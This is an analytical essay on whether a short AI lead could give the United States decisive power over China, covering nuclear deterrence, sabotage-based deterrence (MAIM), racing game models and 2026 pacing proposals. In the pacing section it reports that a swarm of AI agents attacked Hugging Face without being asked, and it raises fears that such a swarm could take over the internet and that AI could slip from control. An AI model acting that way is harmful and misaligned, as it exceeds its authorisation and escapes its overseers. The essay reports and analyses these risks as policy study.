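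The most important difference is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could bomb Baghdad without putting Washington or London at risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. The Gulf War is at most an example of subnuclear dominance.

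### Disarming a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons let a weaker country threaten a stronger one with unbearable damage, as long as enough of them would survive an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, known as its second-strike capability. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, and imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

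In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how an attacker could try to prevent retaliation. It could try to destroy every weapon before launch, block the launch order, or shoot the missiles down in flight. It would probably combine all three, so that each could make up for failures in the others.

Destroying all of a rival's nuclear missiles would require near-perfect reliability. Suppose the rival has 300 missiles and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.96 percent chance against each. With the original 99 percent chance, missile defences that stopped nine out of ten survivors would raise the chance that nothing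 gets through from about 5 percent to 74 percent.

This calculation treats each missile separately, but real failures would come in groups. One missed Chinese submarine could carry 12 missiles, and a decoy that fooled the attacker's sensors once would probably fool them everywhere.

Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones, more than half of them slow drones. At that rate, about three weapons still get through. They would do limited damage with conventional warheads but could destroy three cities with nuclear ones.

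### Finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. In recent academic work, researchers are fairly confident that submarines will stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that might expose them and found that only AI analysis of sonar recordings would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

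Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors help the defender more than the attacker. China and Russia keep their submarines close to home, where they can lay sensors and mines and threaten any American submarine sent to find them. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. But Winter-Levy says the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, though never well enough to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent.

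Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He says large fleets of satellites could use radar to spot submarines' wakes and lasers to see up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones could then follow the submarines. This has been too expensive so far, but he thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. He acknowledges that the radar works only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and satellites can't track a submarine continuously.

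Much of this disagreement is about time. Stefanick means 20 years of research at roughly the usual pace, which might take only two if AI made research ten times as fast. But faster research can't make seawater transparent to radar, and someone would still have to build the drones and put them in waters that China defends. China would also be speeding up its own research. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that technologies that could expose hidden weapons could also provide better ways to deceive the searcher.

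Truck-mounted missile launchers are probably more vulnerable than submarines. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. But a defender can respond cheaply with tunnels, dummy trucks, netting over roads and faster driving, none of which requires an equally good AI model.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that recent Israeli and Ukrainian strikes on strategic forces show that it is getting harder for such forces to survive an attack. But those strikes hit unprotected targets, and destroying many targets is far easier than destroying all of them. China is also adding about 350 missile silos by the 2030s. Silos are easy to find, but an attacker has to hit each one almost directly before the defender decides to launch.

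### Missile defence and command systems

The American mainland currently has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles. Golden Dome would add interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects that engaging just ten missiles launched almost at once would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. The CBO puts the cost of the whole system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years and says the system still could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the CBO's estimate is not for the system he is building.

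So many satellites are needed because they circle the Earth, and at any moment most are too far from the launch site to intercept a missile. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) uses a model in which the number of satellites needed grows with the number of missiles launched together from one area. If it grows in proportion, 100 missiles would require 78,000 satellites, costing $1.7 trillion at the budget office's price. Pimpale's tenfold saving would cut this to about $170 billion, close to the Pentagon's $185 billion estimate for Golden Dome.

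But Pimpale's figures don't easily support a tenfold saving. Research and administration made up between 49 and 69 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined. If AI cut those costs by nine tenths and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects production costs to fall somewhat, because engineering and testing account for much of the price of components.

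Deploying the interceptors quickly enough is another problem. SpaceX took about seven years to build its Starlink network of more than 10,000 satellites. At ten times that pace, launching 78,000 interceptors would take more than five years, and by then the earliest would be falling out of orbit. A rival could see the launches and might strike before all the interceptors were in place.

The rival could also make the network too small by switching to missiles that burn for less time. Stein and colleagues mention a North Korean missile that burns for 289 seconds. If the defender needs 45 seconds to detect a launch and respond, its interceptors have 244 seconds to reach the missile. Russia's solid-fuelled Topol burns for about 180 seconds, which leaves 135. The area an interceptor can cover shrinks roughly with the square of the time available, so stopping the Topol would take about three times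 as many satellites. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

An attack on command systems might need less hardware. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, though its effects are hard to predict. A successful attack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down more launchers. But nuclear states use several separate communication systems and bury some bunkers 700 metres deep. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because the rival might discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a war.

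### Whether leaders would act on it

A president would have to risk American cities on a plan nobody could test. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust a model to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect an attack would have to be. Most academic theorists think an attack would be pointless if even a tenth of a large arsenal survived. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, the ability to destroy most of a rival's weapons could matter even without a war, because a rival that expected to lose them might back down in a crisis.

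The strongest argument that a short lead could threaten a nuclear deterrent is that AI might improve faster than the rival can adapt. China would see sensors being installed across the ocean and have years to respond, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in how American agencies analysed data they already had. Even then, the United States would have to attack with existing weapons and rely on unproven intelligence.

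*Superintelligence Strategy* compares sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. But the Aztecs had no weapon that could destroy Madrid.

### Compute as a workforce

On Parrack's nine-to-one compute ratio, the United States could run nine AI workers for every Chinese one, but its total workforce, human and AI, would not be nine times as large. Epoch AI's estimates imply that in early 2026 the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about two million. If each H100-equivalent ran one AI worker around the clock, about four times a human working week, the United States would gain the equivalent of 60 million people and China eight million. China would still have far more labour in total, because it has more than 730 million human workers and the United States has about 160 million. With ten AI workers per H100-equivalent, the totals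 would be nearly level. The American advantage would become overwhelming only if AI workers greatly outnumbered people or were much better at their jobs.

These workers would also need laboratories, machines and factories. China accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing by value, and the United States produces about 60 percent as much as China. If output rose with the square root of both the number of AI workers and the number of factories, a country with nine times its rival's workers and 60 percent of its factories would produce about 2.3 times as much as the rival. If factories alone limited output, the extra workers would add nothing until they had helped to build more factories.

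China is also far ahead in installing robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about 34,000 in the United States. In a war that consumed millions of cheap drones, China's factories might matter more than better designs. Japan, Germany and South Korea, which are American allies and major manufacturers, make up part of the difference.

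### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, more than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained many more mechanical engineers and used machine tools across many industries. Japan later led in parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers.

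*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) applies similar reasoning to China. Luong wrote it for the congressional commission that had earlier proposed a Manhattan-style AI programme. He argues that cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robotics, where their use generates data that American companies can't easily get, and that controls on advanced chips do little to stop this. Beijing made widespread adoption the centre of its AI policy in August 2025. But much of the paper's evidence concerns prices, plans and downloads. For example, developers have built 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, which shows that Qwen is popular but doesn't show that Chinese factories have become more productive.

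Ding's theory doesn't clearly favour China either. He has argued that China spreads new technologies through its economy less well than its record of invention suggests. His historical cases may also be a poor guide to superintelligence, because people had to learn to use machine tools and computers. An AI worker could redesign a company's procedures and train its staff, which might cut adoption time from decades to years. Regulation, construction and unwilling customers would still slow adoption.

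Aschenbrenner thinks that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade. The gap depends on how long a rival goes without the same technology. Suppose two economies of equal size each grow at 5 percent a year until they get superintelligence, which raises growth by the same amount in both, and the rival gets it later. The table shows the size of the leader's economy relative to the rival's when the rival catches up in AI.

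| Lead | Growth rises to 30 percent a year | Growth rises to 100 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.13 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 5 years | 2.9 times | 25 times |

Even a very large economic advantage may not let a country control a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic weight but can't make it give up what it cares about most. Economic growth is therefore a more plausible route to preeminence than to a decisive strategic advantage, though it could pay for weapons later.

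### How long a lead each route would need

The estimates below assume that AI speeds up research about tenfold and that the leader can build hardware much faster than it does today.

| Route | Lead needed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and intelligence | Months | How quickly the rival repairs its systems |
| Gulf War-style superiority in conventional weapons | 2 to 5 years | How fast factories and armies can change |
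| Disarming China's nuclear forces | At least 5 years, and possibly unattainable | Whether any leader could be sure of success |
| An economy ten times the rival's | 4 to 11 years | How fast the leader's economy could grow |

Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of a few months might be decisive. That would require hacking, small drone swarms or some unforeseen weapon to work before the leader has built much, which nobody can rule out. But a seven-month lead is too short for any of the other routes, and the two-year lead he calls healthy would be barely enough for conventional superiority on favourable assumptions.

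The same lead would be a bigger advantage over countries without an AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give their owner time to build better defences. China could use that time well because it has strong models of its own. Russia has many more warheads but little AI, so it might keep its deterrent for years while its economy and conventional forces became obsolete. Smaller nuclear states would be weaker still, unless China or the United States shared its technology with them.

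## How a rival might respond to falling behind

A seven-month lead is probably too short for the United States to dominate China, but Chinese leaders would have to choose a response before they knew how powerful the next American models would be. A country that expects to become powerless has a reason to act while it still can, even if nobody has threatened it.

### Why the leader's promises are hard to believe

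War harms both sides, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail. One reason, which he called a commitment problem, is that a country about to become much stronger can't bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is strong enough to break it.

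Suppose China and the United States share influence worth 10 points a year for ten years, and the United States will have superintelligence after the first year. If they fought now, each would have a 50 percent chance of winning all 100 points, and each would lose 15 points from the fighting. War is therefore worth 35 points to each side. Both would do better with a deal that gave China 4 points a year and the United States 6, or 40 and 60 in total.

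After the first year, though, the United States would win any war, so it could keep China's remaining 36 points for itself. China can count on at most 10 points, all from the first year. Attacking is worth 35 points to China, so it attacks, even though both countries would have preferred the deal.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid. If superintelligence cut China's chance of winning a later war only from 50 percent to 45, China could still expect 25.5 points from fighting later, so the United States would have to offer it at least that much. If China also received all 10 points from the first year, peace would be worth at least 35.5 to it, slightly more than going to war immediately. So a lead that grows slowly is less provocative than one that AI-run research suddenly widens.

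The damage from war matters just as much. If war did China more than 40 points of damage, China would wait, even if it expected to end up with almost nothing. A nuclear war would surely do more damage than that. Hacking a data centre would harm China far less if the United States didn't retaliate, so the commitment problem is more likely to lead to sabotage than to open war.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International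 Security* (2025) that AI could change the balance within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had a long time to work out how to live with nuclear weapons.

How a rival responds depends a lot on what its leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. AI experts who convince governments that superintelligence is coming could therefore make an attack more likely.

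The leader could try to make its promises more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers methods such as tying one's own hands, which means arranging to suffer a heavy penalty for breaking a promise. In the example above, the penalty would have to exceed 36 points. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment between states is strong enough when survival is at stake.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

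*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each state would warn its rivals that it would disable any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. It might start by secretly corrupting training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would make the bid.

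MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM would stop a project before it finished, and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference in a formula. A nuclear first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

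(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when π is 50 percent, and 910 when it is 10 percent. Strong retaliation therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting isn't safe, because the leader either dominates the follower or loses control of its AI and ruins them both. But the model simply assumes that coming first brings total domination.

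MAIM would work only if China could see what American laboratories were doing. Large data centres are easy to find, but satellite pictures don't show what the chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the people who proposed MAIM underestimate this difficulty. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range.

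*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, rates China's intelligence services highly and doubts that American security could stop them from following technical developments. If tighter security did stop them, it would protect the American lead but leave Chinese leaders guessing about American progress, and frightened leaders tend to assume the worst.

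Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours a moratorium on superintelligence, calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it.

A rival would also have to decide when to strike. The plan's suggested red line is fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs, which laboratories are approaching gradually. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. There was no obvious moment for China to attack during that rise, and there may be none between 26 and 90 percent.

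Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

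Wildeford and Delaney use the same nuclear policy to make the opposite point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. If the United States might answer a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China has to worry that sabotaging an American AI project would bring that response. That worry might keep China from carrying out the sabotage that is supposed to deter the United States.

Sabotage would probably slow a project rather than stop it. MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of an American laboratory's chips, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the laboratory's lead would shrink by two to three weeks, plus any time lost to the disruption.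 If the laboratory had 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, an attacker would have to destroy about 71 percent of its chips to make the two equal, and other American laboratories would continue their work.

Repeated attacks could cause longer delays. If each one set all the leading American laboratories back six weeks, five would use up a seven-month lead. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that a state could attack the supply chain for AI chips, which is so fragile that a disruption could last months or years. In war games that MIRI's author has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly.

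Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also objected that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending against sabotage would slow the project down, and that rivals could keep raising the pressure. This is a fair answer, but it relies on punishments beyond sabotage. If wrecking data centres doesn't stop a rival, the next step is to attack something else, which is what makes the plan dangerous.

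In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, and make their infrastructure harder to disable. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so neither side would face a moment when it had to strike. His plan is better suited to that future than to one where AI does years of research in a few months.

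Hendrycks and Khoja are right that many of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since governments will probably spy on and sabotage important AI projects anyway. But the critics are more convincing when they argue that this would be unstable, because neither side could be confident about what the other was doing or how much an attack would achieve.

### Testing the Manhattan Trap

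The case for racing, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe it, assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it had a good chance of winning the race. But if China has a good chance of winning, the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

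The same beliefs imply that the winner is more likely to lose control of its AI. To be decisive against a rival a few months behind, the technology would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, the United States has these payoffs, and China's are the mirror image.

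| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect 10p points from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. On these numbers, holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent.

But the result depends on the 2 in the bottom row, which is the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, the United States would need to think China at least 50 percent likely to hold back to justify holding back itself. If it were worth 11, racing would be better whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses that model. Aschenbrenner and others who want to race think that winning would be worth a great deal, so they would consider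 2 too low.

An example in the paper also favours racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead. But if racing also carried a 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be about 24 percent, and holding back would be better. Even without the risk of war, holding back would be better if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to less than 10 percent.

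Katzke and Futerman show that racing is more dangerous than its advocates usually admit, but not that the United States and China would both be better off holding back. They also leave out a likely case, in which China reaches superintelligence without racing for dominance because its companies follow American ones for commercial reasons. Beijing would then have little reason to attack, since it had never decided that superintelligence was decisive, but the United States would still have a motive to stay ahead.

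The trap argument is most convincing against Aschenbrenner's plan for a two-year lead. A lead that long would give the United States time for safety work, but it would also give China its strongest reason to attack and plenty of time to do it.

### Rare earths, Taiwan and a crash programme

China has less drastic ways to respond than attacking data centres. It dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need licences to export products containing them. Within weeks it had a one-year truce with the United States, described in PC Gamer's *On a scale of 0-10... the meeting was a 12*. China paused the new licence requirement, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

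This is the clearest case so far of China getting the United States to relax a technology restriction, but it did not prevent further ones. In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that a suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. It also quotes an economist who thinks bringing back the rare-earth controls would end the truce. Restricting mineral exports too often would also encourage other countries to open their own mines, much as American chip controls encourage Huawei to make its own chips.

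TSMC's factories in Taiwan make almost every leading AI chip, so a blockade or invasion could stop the supply. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

But stopping TSMC would not help China catch up quickly. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, China had about two million, and American companies would keep the chips they already owned. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need more than 13 years to make up the difference. In Epoch AI's very optimistic case for 2030, Huawei could do it in about a year, so stopping TSMC may become more attractive as Chinese factories improve. Seizing the plants would help China less than it might seem, because they depend on foreign parts and engineers. China would also risk war with the United States, and Taiwan's status matters to Beijing for reasons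 unrelated to AI.

A state crash programme would be less dangerous. China could order its companies to pool their chips and researchers, but even that would probably leave it with less compute than the largest American laboratory. The programme might also start late because, according to IAPS, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might instead look for designs that need less compute, which would leave China further behind if the American approach worked.

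### Whether Beijing is racing

Chinese officials say they are not in a race. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not belong to major countries or be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). When the heads of American laboratories called for slower development in September, Beijing's first response was cool. Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said fear-mongering and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

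The next day Guo sounded more concerned. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that he called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. China had just published the third version of its AI safety framework, and it wants the United Nations to lead on global rules.

These statements are weak evidence of what China intends, because a government secretly racing would say much the same. A country that is behind also has an interest in rules that restrain the country in the lead.

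China's behaviour suggests that it does not expect superintelligence to settle the balance of power within two years. Beijing left about 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, though they would have added about 30 percent to the compute China had early in 2026. Leaving them there to protect Huawei makes more sense if Beijing expects a contest that lasts decades. Fear of hidden vulnerabilities in the chips could also explain the delay, but a government in a desperate race would probably have accepted that risk.

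Outside researchers mostly agree. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Mazarr says that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Several Chinese companies, however, are trying hard to reach the frontier.

If Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence to be decisive, they have little reason to start a war over it now. They could change their minds quickly after a dramatic American success, or after hearing often enough from American leaders that the winner takes everything. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.)

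### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

At a White House summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the first meeting was planned for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other groups.

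Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

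TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major military action, and whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in five seconds has really taken part in the decision. The agreement doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said in an interview that the United States had to stay ahead.

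The incident channel is the more modest step, but it may be more useful. Large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that expected sabotage could easily mistake such a failure for an attack. A working channel would at least let it ask the other side what happened before retaliating.

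## Speed against caution: how much of the lead can be spent

A country could lose its advantage through sabotage or by losing control of its own systems. Checking those systems takes time, which the follower can use to catch up.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing.

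A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is called enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The outcome also depends on what the teams know about each other.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

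s ≤ Δ / e

The leader takes as many precautions as its margin and the level of enmity allow. With a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the margin stays the same, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader wins the race in both cases, and the danger comes from the precautions it skips to make sure of winning.

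One unit of margin is what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. So if full precautions would take a year and enmity is 1, a two-month lead is a margin of about 0.17 and leaves an 83 percent chance of disaster. A seven-month lead leaves 42 percent, and a lead of a year or more leaves none. These aren't forecasts, because the model equates the level of precautions with the chance of success. But they fit Aschenbrenner's claim that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead for safety, while a country two months ahead could not. The model has no threshold between the two cases. Each extra month of lead lowers the risk until there is enough time for full precautions, after which a longer lead makes no difference.

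Information makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because the two firms in their model can react to each other. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is very high, the leading firm gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does. Between these extremes, racing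 and restraint are both stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In most of that middle range, restraint lasts only if each firm can quickly find out when the other has abandoned it. AI companies now keep their best models in-house for months, which gives a firm that secretly abandons restraint time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

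Mutual safety and mutual recklessness can both be stable over a wide range of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between two players who each commit to developing safely or unsafely. Mutual safety becomes stable once the maximum risk of disaster from unsafe play reaches 52 percent, but mutual recklessness also remains stable until that risk passes 92 percent. A player who stays safe against an unsafe rival gets 5.4 points, while one who also plays unsafely gets 68 if there is no disaster. At a 92 percent risk, the unsafe player has an 8 percent chance of getting 68 points, which averages out to about the same 5.4.

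Governments might think similarly. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

### Proposals and delays in 2026

Amodei had once called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going, but in September 2026 he called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

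Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators working inside each laboratory to check. Companies in democracies would agree on limits, and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models.

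He also wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. President Trump rejected the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

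Trump's objection makes sense if the first country to reach some level of AI takes everything. If a few months' lead brings only a few months' advantage, giving up some of it is an ordinary tradeoff.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

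*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, though it may lengthen this. Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.

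A waiting period sets a laboratory back by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, waiting 90 days to use it sets the laboratory back by 15 days. If it would double the speed of research, the setback is 45 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two days in the first case and seven in the second. The delay recurs with every new model, so the rule would slow a laboratory only slightly while AI helps a little. It would slow the laboratory much more once each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is also when Amodei most wants a way to slow development.

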